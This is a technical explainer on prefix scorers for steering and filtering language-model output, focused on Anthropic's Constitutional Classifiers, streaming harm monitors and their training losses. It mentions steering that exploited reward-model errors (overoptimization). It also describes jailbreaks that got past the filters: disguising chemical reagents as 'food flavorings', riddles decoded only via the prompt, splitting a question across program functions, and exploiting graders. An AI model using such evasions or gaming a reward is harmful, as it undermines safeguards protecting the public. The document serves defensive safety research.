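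Later work suggests why larger blocks help. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that the relationship between a prefix's reward and the full response's reward became more clearly linear as the prefix approached full length. A larger block gives the scorer more of the answer to rate and the candidates more room to diverge. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) also uses fixed-size blocks, and it avoids training a scorer by using existing process reward models, which rate partial answers.

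### How small errors build up

Rohatgi and colleagues offer another explanation for weak token-level steering, which is that small errors in the scorer add up over a long text. In one of their two constructed examples, the base model writes random strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the aim is to avoid *c*. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a small fraction. If that fraction is 10%, FUDGE's rule picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 400 letters, that is about 210 *a*'s instead of 200, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 letters it is 5,238 instead of 5,000, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. The steering still avoids *c* in every string, but as the strings get longer, they drift further from the ones it should produce.

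In the other example, the scorer is exact but one token late, so it ignores a prefix's newest token. All candidate tokens then get the same score, and steering has no effect. Steering with blocks of 32 tokens would work much better, because the score would still reflect the first 31. If real scorers detect a bad turn only a few words after it happens, that would help explain why blocks worked where single tokens did not.

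Rohatgi and colleagues' own remedy, VGB, sometimes erases the last token, with a probability that depends on the scores, so it can still undo a mistake after a later score reveals it. They compared VGB with blockwise selection on strings of balanced brackets, using many combinations of block length and number of candidates, and none beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. But VGB's guaranteed running time grows at least with the square of the text's length, and a streaming system cannot erase a token the user has already read.

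### Moving the scorer to another model

A value function is defined for one base model, but Mudgal and colleagues applied a trained scorer to a different base model without retraining the scorer and report that the method still worked. They also combined the scorer with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the model's weights on preference pairs. To reach a win rate of about 0.7 against the original model, blockwise selection needed 32 candidates per block with the original model, but only four with a DPO-trained model and the same scorer.

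The old values can be wrong for a new base model even if its scores improve. If the new model finishes every prefix a little more safely, the old values are all too low, but they may still rank the prefixes correctly, and blockwise selection uses only the ranking.

### Combining rewards, and a caution about safety

A value is an average, so the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their values. This lets a user combine two trained scorers and change their weights at any time. When Mudgal and colleagues added a length scorer to a safety scorer in the preprint, replies became longer but won fewer safety comparisons. Best-of-$K$ with the safety reward alone made replies about three times as long, perhaps because the reward model associated length with safety. Blockwise selection left the length mostly unchanged, probably because it compares blocks of equal length.

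The preprint also reports token-level results in which steering for safety made replies less safe. Mudgal and colleagues scored the steered replies with a larger reward model that had not been used in the steering, and set the base model's average safety score to 1. CD-FUDGE scored below 1 at every strength they tried, and the method later named CD-Q scored between 0.95 and 1.02 at moderate strengths. At the highest strength, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.73. The reward model used to train the scorers gave higher scores, with most of those for steering towards safety between 1.00 and 1.07. Mudgal and colleagues attribute part of the difference to overoptimization, meaning that the steering exploited errors in the reward model it was trained on. They conclude that applying such methods to safety calls for "extreme caution".

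## Constitutional Classifiers: a prefix scorer that stops the answer

Mudgal and colleagues' warning was about steering, where a scorer's errors change which words the model chooses. A filter uses the score only to decide whether to let the answer continue. In January 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published such a filter in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic designed it to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The main concern was universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that work on almost any question in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

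The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the model answers. The output classifier is the prefix scorer, which rates the answer after every token and can halt it. Because the output classifier doesn't read the prompt, it could miss an answer written in a code that only the prompt explains. So Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code.

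### Training texts written to order

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A helpful-only model, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests, wrote questions in each category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic translated and paraphrased these texts, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless material from contractors. Each answer has one label for the whole sequence.

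As with GeDi's guide, the scores therefore describe the continuations in the training collection, not those of the guarded model. Anthropic does not need the score to be a true probability, though, because it sets the threshold by experiment. For a later version of the system, Anthropic tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. It measured false alarms on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and on a set of harmless requests that models often refuse. If every score were doubled, this procedure would choose thresholds twice as high, but it can't correct a scorer that overrates only some kinds of harmless text.

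### The loss, term by term

The output classifier is a fine-tuned Claude model with a value head, a linear layer that turns the model's internal state at token $t$ into a number $z_t$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts $z_t$ into a probability. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability of harm after $t$ tokens, the training loss for one answer is

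$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(x_{1:T}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-y\log p_t - (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

The sum is binary cross-entropy on every prefix, with the label of the whole answer as the target. With $p_t = \sigma(z_t)$, it matches how Yang and Klein trained FUDGE. They predicted a wanted attribute and Anthropic predicts an unwanted one, but because there are only two outcomes, the probability of one is one minus the probability of the other.

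| Part of the training | FUDGE | Anthropic's output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Every prefix of each text | Every prefix of each text |
| Label | Whether the finished text has the attribute | Whether the finished text is harmful |
| Loss on a prefix | Binary classification; a contrastive loss for rhyme and topic | Binary cross-entropy |
| Next-token prediction | None described | Added, with weight $\lambda$ |
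| Scorer | Small recurrent network | Fine-tuned Claude model |
| Prediction compared with the label | Current score | Current score at first, running maximum later |

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the standard language-modelling loss for next-token prediction. Anthropic uses it as a regularizer, to limit overfitting while the model learns to classify. GeDi's training also combined a language-modelling loss with a classification loss, but GeDi computes its score from its next-token predictions, and Anthropic's classifier doesn't use its own when it scores an answer.

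Anthropic's input classifier reads a complete text and writes a label as its next token. In a direct comparison, this method was more accurate than a value head for both the input and output classifiers, though the gap was smaller for outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* suggests several reasons: writing a label is closer to what the model learned in its original training, the prompt can explain what to look for, and the value head is a new layer that may overfit.

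Anthropic still chose the value head for outputs because it made streaming simpler. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a later output filter, explains that generating a label after every token would multiply the computation by the label's length. A classifier with a value head can reuse its work on the prefix, as RAD's reward model does.

### The running maximum

A filter makes a decision at every token, and each decision can be a false alarm. If the score wrongly exceeded the threshold at one token in 10,000, independently each time, the filter would stop about 6% of harmless 600-token answers. A low score at the next token would not help, because the answer would already have ended.

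Anthropic therefore changed the prediction $p_t$ from the current score to the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t}\,\sigma(z_s)$$

This running maximum crosses the threshold when the filter stops the answer, and it can't decrease. The table shows how the running maximum changes the loss for a harmless four-token answer with a false alarm at the second token.

| Token | Score | Loss on the score | Running maximum | Loss on the maximum |
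|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| Total | | 1.64 | | 3.72 |

With the running maximum, the false alarm adds to the loss at every later token, which suits a filter that can't resume an answer it has stopped. In a harmful answer, later low scores don't add to the loss once the score has risen, so the scorer isn't penalised if a dangerous recipe ends with a harmless remark. *Kelp* has the same aim but uses a softer method, an extra loss term that penalises drops in the score from one token to the next.

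The running maximum also changes what the scorer learns about ambiguous openings. Suppose a harmful and a harmless answer share their first 10 tokens, and the next 90 tokens make it obvious which is which. Trained on the current score, the scorer should give the opening 0.5, the share of such answers that are harmful. With the running maximum, a score of $s$ on the opening also sets a minimum for the rest of the harmless answer. The harmful answer adds to the loss only on its first 10 tokens, since its score can then rise to nearly 1, but the harmless one adds to it on all 100:

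$$\ell(s) = -10\log s - 100\log(1-s)$$

This loss is lowest at $s = 10/110$, or about 0.09. Even if nine in ten answers with this opening were harmful, the best score would be 0.47 instead of 0.90. The best score for the opening falls as the rest of the answer gets longer.

The paper describes this effect as predictions rising only when the model is confident that the full answer will be harmful. The labels still describe outcomes, but the score no longer estimates the probability of a harmful one. It stays low until the evidence is strong, as a content score would. That should reduce false alarms, but it can also delay stopping the answer.

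Training on the running maximum is difficult because the gradient reaches only the token with the highest score so far. If a 600-token answer has its highest score at token 40, the losses from token 40 onwards affect only that token's score, and the scores of the last 560 tokens get no correction. Early in training, the scores are nearly arbitrary, so the highest one may belong to an irrelevant word. If the answer is harmful, training then raises that word's score further.

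Anthropic dealt with this by changing the prediction gradually:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega\max_{s \le t}\sigma(z_s)$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training. When $\omega$ is 0.5, a current score of 0.2 after an earlier peak of 0.7 gives a prediction of 0.45. Every token contributes to training at the start, but only the running maximum does in the last quarter. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that using the maximum improved performance but doesn't give the size of the improvement. In its 2026 successor, a different loss worked better for a simpler kind of scorer.

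### Does it stop early enough?

Anthropic's automated tests mostly gave the classifiers complete answers. A scorer could do well on such a test by recognising a dangerous recipe at its last token, when a user watching the stream would already have read everything. To check for this, Anthropic ran a separate test on the later version of its system, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons:

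1. The researchers collected 10,000 complete answers to automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.70% of the attempts.
2. They took the attempts that the output classifier had blocked and the input classifier had not, and cut each answer at the first token whose score exceeded the threshold. The remaining text was what a user would have seen.
3. A language model compared each shortened answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question and judged whether it was harmful.

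The judge marked 117 of the shortened answers as harmful, which is 1.17% of the 10,000 attempts. "Too late" therefore means that the judge considered the text before the stop already harmful, not that the stop came after a set number of tokens. We can't tell from the test how far into an answer the classifier usually stopped it.

The 1.17% is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including those that the input classifier blocked, where the output classifier's timing made no difference. The share of the output classifier's own stops that came too late is therefore higher, but the paper doesn't report how many answers it stopped. If it stopped 1,000, nearly 12% of those stops came too late; if it stopped 5,000, about 2% did. The system never blocked another 330 attempts. Some of those may have produced nothing harmful, but together with the 117 late stops, as many as 4.47% of the attempts could have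 given the user harmful text.

The result also depends on how the judge treats partial information. An answer cut off after the first few steps of a recipe may look harmless compared with the full recipe, even though the user keeps those steps. A filter that stopped every answer at its first token would get a perfect score on this test, so readers also need to know how many harmless answers the system refuses.

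The test assumes that the software stops at the flagged token. During an earlier round of testing by hired attackers, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. One attack at first looked like a universal jailbreak because of this error. The average answer in a sample of Anthropic's normal traffic was 607 tokens long, so the error could expose about a fifth of an answer of that length.

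### Red teaming the prototype

That earlier round tested a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, a practice called red teaming, and estimates that 183 of them took an active part. Participants had ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed, so they had more feedback than a real attacker would. It estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high.

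A language model graded each answer against a checklist of the information a helpful-only model had given. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. None of the participants' 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed on more than five.

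The most successful attacks mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others asked for very long answers, which gained points through their length. Anthropic believes many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted.

The prototype's thresholds were so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. A filter that refuses this much will stop many attacks even if its scorer separates harmful text from harmless text only moderately well, so the prototype's resistance to attack is weak evidence about how a system suitable for everyday use would perform.

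### What the output classifier added

Anthropic later ran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts through four versions of the model. An attack counted as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's answer.

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% |
| Safety-trained model | 14% |
| Safety-trained model with the input classifier | 2% |
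| Safety-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to just 16% of the prompts. The paper suggests that participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, and that many prompts therefore no longer asked for the forbidden information.

Adding the output classifier, which is the prefix scorer, lowered the attack success rate from 2% to 0.5%, so it stopped three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had let through. Together, the two classifiers lowered the rate by 13.5 percentage points from the safety-trained model's 14%. The input classifier accounts for 12 of those points and the output classifier for 1.5.

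That split depends on the order in which Anthropic added the classifiers. The paper gives no result for the output classifier alone. If that classifier stopped three quarters of all successful attacks by itself, the rate would fall from 14% to 3.5%, and the input classifier would look like the smaller addition. But the attacks that get past the input classifier may be unusually hard or easy for the output classifier, so the three-quarters figure may not apply to the attacks that the input classifier blocks.

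Another experiment suggests that scoring the output has an advantage. When Anthropic tested the later classifiers on prompts disguised in ways missing from the training data, the output classifier did better than it did on familiar attacks. The paper gives two possible explanations. Disguises that were new to the input classifier did not necessarily produce answers that were new to the output classifier. Some disguises also made the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

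The refusal figures combine both classifiers, so we can't tell how many of the prototype's refusals came from the prefix scorer stopping an answer midway and how many came from the input classifier blocking a prompt.

### Refusals and cost in the later version

For the later version, Anthropic trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the prototype. It also added more training data and many more examples of harmless content. On automated attacks that used unfamiliar disguises, the guarded model blocked more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the safety-trained model alone. Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4% of attacks on the guarded model succeeded.

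The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. According to the announcement, the increase was not statistically significant. Comparing 0.38% with the prototype's 44% overstates the progress because the later version screened only for chemical-weapons content, while the prototype covered all CBRN weapons. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, still far below the prototype's rate.

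False alarms were more common on chemistry. In 1,000 WildChat conversations about the subject, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. They score some harmless chemistry text too high, and raising a single threshold to correct this would let more attacks through. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, and the paper concludes that smaller ones aren't good enough at chemistry.

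Anthropic estimates that the two classifiers add 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Most of this overhead comes from the input classifier, because prompts are much longer than answers. In the traffic sample behind the estimate, the average prompt, with its context, was about 19,323 tokens long, and the average answer was 607. The output classifier processes about 3% of the combined tokens, and since both classifiers start from the same model, it accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the overhead. The estimate assumes that the output classifier processes each answer all at once. Scoring tokens one at a time as they arrive usually uses the hardware less efficiently, so the actual overhead of streaming may be higher.

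### Universal jailbreaks after the prototype

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them answered all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. Some of the most successful strategies disguised the answer so that the output classifier did not detect it.

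A later round of red teaming better shows how the two-classifier design performs at a practical refusal rate. For the 2026 successor to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic rebuilt the design to guard Claude Sonnet 3.7, with thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Across 695,000 queries, red teamers found 13 attacks that each got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the red teamers reported that each of the four took an average of 27 hours to find.

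## Two later filters that changed what the scorer is trained to say

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier learned from a label for the whole answer, and only the running maximum kept its score low on ambiguous openings. Two later filters changed the training more directly. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on labels for single words as well as whole answers. Anthropic's successor system, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), kept the whole-answer labels but gave most of the weight in the loss to the tokens with the highest scores.

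### A moderator that has only seen finished answers

Most moderation tools are classifiers trained on complete texts. To moderate a streaming answer, some developers rerun the classifier after each step, treating the text so far as complete. Li and colleagues call this partial detection with a full-detection model and point to a mismatch between training and use. As with reward models, training on complete texts does not constrain the scores of unfinished ones.

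To measure the loss in performance, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four classifiers on complete answers and tested each one on complete answers and on prefixes. In the prefix test, an answer counted as harmful once a set number of its prefixes had scored above a threshold. They tuned the number and the threshold for each model. They report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. For harmful answers, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the model flags).

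| Model | Complete answers | Prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 96.4 | 93.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The drop in F1 comes mostly from flagging harmless answers. Li and colleagues had expected the mismatch to make a moderator stop harmful answers late. On prefixes, the largest Qwen model caught 98.4% of the harmful answers but also flagged 36.8% of the harmless ones. Even the strictest settings they tried, which required ten flags with scores above 0.9, did not prevent these false alarms.

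### Labelling words by rule

The monitor learns from FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label on every word. Li and colleagues started with 8,338 harmful and 29,564 harmless answers from WildGuard, a public dataset for training moderation models. They had a language model without safety training write more, and a majority vote of three moderation systems decided which of these were harmful. That brought the harmful answers to 14,064. The word labels then took three steps:

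1. A language model split each answer into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or harmless.
2. Li and colleagues kept only harmful answers with at least one harmful sentence and harmless answers with none.
3. In the harmful sentences, they used a part-of-speech tagger to find the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and labelled those words harmful. Every other word got the label harmless.

In "Guess or crack the password", for instance, "guess", "crack" and "password" count as harmful, and "or" and "the" do not. Li and colleagues first tried two other methods. One marked words whose probabilities differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the answer was harmless. Monitors trained on those labels reached macro F1 scores of 89.9 and 92.8, compared with 97.9 for the part-of-speech rule. These scores measure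 how well the monitors classify whole answers, so they don't show which labels are right about individual words.

The word labels are close to a content target, since a harmless sentence gets harmless labels even when a harmful one follows. Within a sentence, though, a word's label also depends on the words after it. The labelling model marked "Guess" as harmful, although it could begin a harmless sentence, because the model's input included the words that followed.

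The second step also made the collection easier to classify. It kept 91% of the harmful answers but only 55% of the harmless ones. The labelling model's instructions in the first step were to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences, so many of the discarded answers were probably harmless treatments of sensitive subjects, which are the hard cases for a streaming filter. *FreoStream* (2026), which presents a later filter, lists over-refusal of sensitive but benign text as one of two main weaknesses of such filters, because they can't see what comes next. Li and colleagues took their test answers from the same filtered collection.

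### Training on words and answers together

The monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with two output layers. One gives each token a score $s_t$. The other reads the model's state at the last token and gives the whole answer a score $s_{\text{full}}$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}$$

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy on the token labels and the answer's label. The third ties the two kinds of score together:

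$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - s_{\text{full}} + s_{\text{full}}\cdot\max_t s_t\big)$$

The loss encodes the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If the answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. Li and colleagues also want every token of a harmless answer to count as harmless, but the loss hardly enforces that. With an answer score of 0.1 and a highest token score of 0.9, it is only 0.01, so the model has to learn this second rule from the token labels.

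The ablation is consistent with this interpretation. Without the logic term, the share of harmful answers that the three monitors caught fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. Training without any token labels caused frequent false alarms.

After training, Li and colleagues remove the layer that scores whole answers. The monitor stops an answer after $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold, with $k = 4$ in the main results. Raising $k$ increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

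One example suggests that the monitor learned more than the word labels. An answer about poaching first calls it illegal and damaging, then says "However" and gives a step-by-step guide. Li and colleagues report that the monitor responded to the "However". Their labelling rule marks only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, so the monitor probably learned this cue from the loss terms that concern the whole answer.

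### What stopping at 18% depends on

The abstract of *From Judgment to Interference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports a macro F1 above 0.95 from seeing the first 18% of tokens on average, but the 18% average covers only the harmful answers that the monitor stopped. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. The monitor has to read all of a harmless answer before passing it, so the F1 score does not describe verdicts reached after 18% of the text.

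The 18% also depends on how early the test answers turn harmful. Li and colleagues don't report where the first harmful word falls. They show that harmful words are spread roughly evenly over the answers, and argue that the monitor therefore can't rely on position. An even spread also implies that the harm starts early. The harmful answers average 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first would appear at the second sentence on average, about 6% of the way in. The true figure is probably higher, because real answers often open with a disclaimer. Still, a monitor that stops at 18% has processed almost four sentences and may not need to predict anything. If the harm began halfway through, the monitor could stop that early only by forecasting or by judging the request.

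Judging the request alone would work well on this collection. Flagging every answer to a harmful prompt would catch 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers (98.8%) and wrongly flag 37.5% of the harmless ones, for a macro F1 of 78.3. The largest Qwen model performed almost identically on prefixes. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that this model reacted to the harmful subject, which even a refusal mentions, rather than to how the answer handled it.

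The monitor did much better. The 7-billion-parameter version flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers, so it must have passed at least nine in ten of the safe answers to harmful prompts. However, many of those safe answers are probably refusals, which are easy to recognize from two words, "I'm sorry".

A harder test uses two answers to the same prompt, one of which turns harmful partway through. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports such a test on 332 pairs, using a filter trained on data in which 97.8% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. The filter stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe answer, as a filter that judged the answers poorly would sometimes do, so it was evidently judging the prompt. Its median stop on the harmful answers came 40 tokens before the harm began, which could be mistaken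 for accurate prediction if the test had not included the safe answers.

*HaloGuard 2.0* did not include Li and colleagues' monitor in this test. FineHarm gives the monitor less reason to judge the prompt, since more than half the sentences in its harmful answers are labeled harmless. But in *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first explicitly harmful token in 300 answers, and found that the monitor tended to stop before that token. Fang and colleagues, who present a rival filter, attribute this to overreaction to keywords. A monitor that predicted harm well would also stop early, and a set of answers that all turn harmful can't distinguish the two explanations.

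The monitor's high F1 score did not carry over to other data either. Fang and colleagues measured its F1 for harmful answers at 59.8, 83.4 and 80.4 on three public benchmarks, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. The lowest score may reflect the benchmark more than the monitor, since only Fang and colleagues' own filter scored above 64 there. The other two scores still suggest that the monitor matches full detection mainly on answers like those in its training data.

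### The shared-prefix argument

Word labels are one way to keep the score low on a harmless opening. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Constitutional Classifiers++* both start from whole-answer labels instead. *ADTGuard* progressively refines an estimate of where the harm begins, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* changes how much each token counts in training.

The paper justifies this with an example of two texts that share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Standard training on whole-text labels pushes the opening's score to 0.5, as in the earlier example of two answers with the same first 10 tokens. The paper argues that the opening should score low because it is "genuinely harmless".

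For an outcome target, 0.5 is correct because half of the texts that begin this way turn out harmful. The number is useful for steering because the software can use it to choose an opening that leads to harm less often.

A filter that halts must instead choose whether to stop now or wait. The user has not yet read anything harmful, and the filter will score the text again after the next token. If it stops now, it cuts off a harmless answer half the time. If it waits until the two texts diverge, it can stop the harmful one and let the other continue. A threshold above 0.5 would prevent the early stop for this pair, but not in general. If a training collection contains many harmful texts written to order, 95% of the texts with some innocuous opening might be harmful, and the correct outcome score for that opening would then be 0.95.

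Waiting is safe only while the text is harmless, which is hard to judge when a recipe reveals a little more with each step.

### Weighting the loss towards high scores

Anthropic applied its remedy to a linear probe, a single layer that reads the internal activations of the guarded model instead of processing the text again. The first change is to average the probe's raw scores, or logits, over the last 16 tokens:

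$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token gets a logit of 4 and the fifteen before it get −3. The 4 alone corresponds to a 98% probability of harm, but the average of all sixteen is −2.6, or about 7%. The average also reacts more slowly to real harm. If every token from some point on gets a 4, the average rises above zero only after seven of them. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number.

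The second change weights each token's loss by its own score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=16}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=16}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy and $y$ is the label of the whole exchange (prompt and answer). Anthropic set the temperature $\tau$ to 1. A very large $\tau$ would weight all tokens equally, as in FUDGE's training, and a very small one would count only the highest-scoring token.

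Suppose an exchange has four scored positions with averaged logits of −3, −3, −3 and 3. The last position gets 99% of the weight.

| Exchange with these scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 0.80 | 3.03 |

The probe's loss on the harmful exchange is now almost zero, although the first three positions have low scores. In the harmless exchange, the single false alarm adds nearly four times as much loss as before.

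The same weights pull down the score of a shared opening. In the earlier example, two answers share their first 10 tokens and differ in the other 90. Suppose the shared tokens have a logit of 0, and the rest have a logit of 5 in the harmful answer and −5 in the harmless one. The opening then gets less than 0.1% of the weight in the harmful answer, because the later tokens score much higher, and 94% in the harmless answer, because they score much lower. If we treat the weights as fixed, training pushes the opening's score down more than a thousand times as hard as it pushes it up.

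The probe can't avoid the loss by giving every position a low score, because the weights always add up to one. A harmful exchange in which every position has a logit of −3 still has a loss of 3.05, and the gradient raises whichever scores are highest. The running maximum of 2025 had a similar effect but could correct only one token at a time, whereas softmax weights can spread the correction across several high-scoring tokens.

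For the ablation, Anthropic used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break its filters, and set every probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe with neither averaging nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one reduced that number, and adding both reduced it most. The combination also beat the running maximum and the version that introduces the maximum gradually. Averaging worked best over about 16 tokens. The best probe, which read all layers of the model, let about 1.4% of the attacks through. It nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

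This test counts an attack as blocked if the score crosses the threshold at any point in the answer, so it would not detect the most likely drawback of both changes, which is that the filter stops the answer later. Anthropic checked the timing of its 2025 classifier separately, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no such check for the probe.

### Other ways to constrain the score over time

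*Kelp*, from October 2025, had already addressed the same problem with whole-answer labels. Its loss pushes the scores of the first ten tokens of every answer towards harmless and those of the last ten towards the answer's label. In between, one term penalises any change in score from one token to the next, and another is meant to penalise drops. As printed, the second term's formula penalises rises unless its scores are for the harmless class, so it may contain a sign error.

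*Kelp* has a similar aim to Anthropic's, but it fixes in advance which tokens should score low, whereas Anthropic's weights depend on the scores. When an answer is harmful from its first word, *Kelp*'s loss trains ten tokens towards the wrong label. The loss also favours scores that stay high once they rise, while Anthropic's average can fall again.

*Kelp*'s experiments show why a filter needs some constraint of this kind. One version had a recurrent memory, which carries a summary of the risk from token to token, but was trained only on the last token. On WildGuard prompts, it reached an F1 of 0.84 when only its final score counted and 0.51 when any token could stop the answer. Adding the new loss raised the F1 with any-token stopping to 0.83. In a simpler classifier without memory, the same loss lowered that F1 from 0.50 to 0.41, so the loss did not help by itself.

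*SentGuard* (2026) checks each complete sentence and releases only text that has passed. It doesn't score single tokens because those scores are unstable and often cause false alarms. Holtzman and colleagues similarly applied their contradiction scorer only once a sentence was complete.

### Why the new classifier reads the prompt

The 2025 output classifier received only the answer, and attackers exploited that. Some had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", or hide a procedure in a riddle whose meaning was clear only from the prompt. Others got a forbidden question past the input classifier by scattering it across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to reassemble and answer it.

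Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. In 226,000 queries, red teamers found two attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions. At the older design's rate, that many queries would have produced about four such attacks, so the improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a few cases.

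A classifier that reads the prompt can also learn to judge only the prompt, as the *HaloGuard 2.0* pairs showed. Anthropic's weighted loss discourages this to the extent that the training data contains safe answers to suspicious prompts, since an early false alarm on one of them would add a lot to the loss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not report a test with matched pairs.

### Refusals, attacks and deployment

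In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, a larger exchange classifier scores the text too, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the response. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore uses extra computation but doesn't block the user's answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

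The system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic when Anthropic ran it from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a web page about the system, calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is smaller when compared with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Two intermediate systems without the probe refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

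Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one attack that got it to answer more than five of the eight questions, and none that got it to answer all eight. At the old design's rate, we would expect about four attacks that got more than five answers, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate systems, using automated tools and considerable effort.

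The paper calls the December trial a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it, but also says the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. On its page, Anthropic describes the month as deployment and puts the added computation at about 1%. Anthropic names no later model there that the system protects, so the page does not show which filter the company uses in late 2026.

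For future work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests "incorporating classifier signals directly into model sampling processes". GeDi and FUDGE did this with their own scorers in 2020 and 2021, but the paper cites neither. Anthropic's probe would be awkward to use this way because its training lowers the scores of all harmless-looking openings alike, which would leave the sampler little basis for choosing among them until the text had already started to turn harmful.

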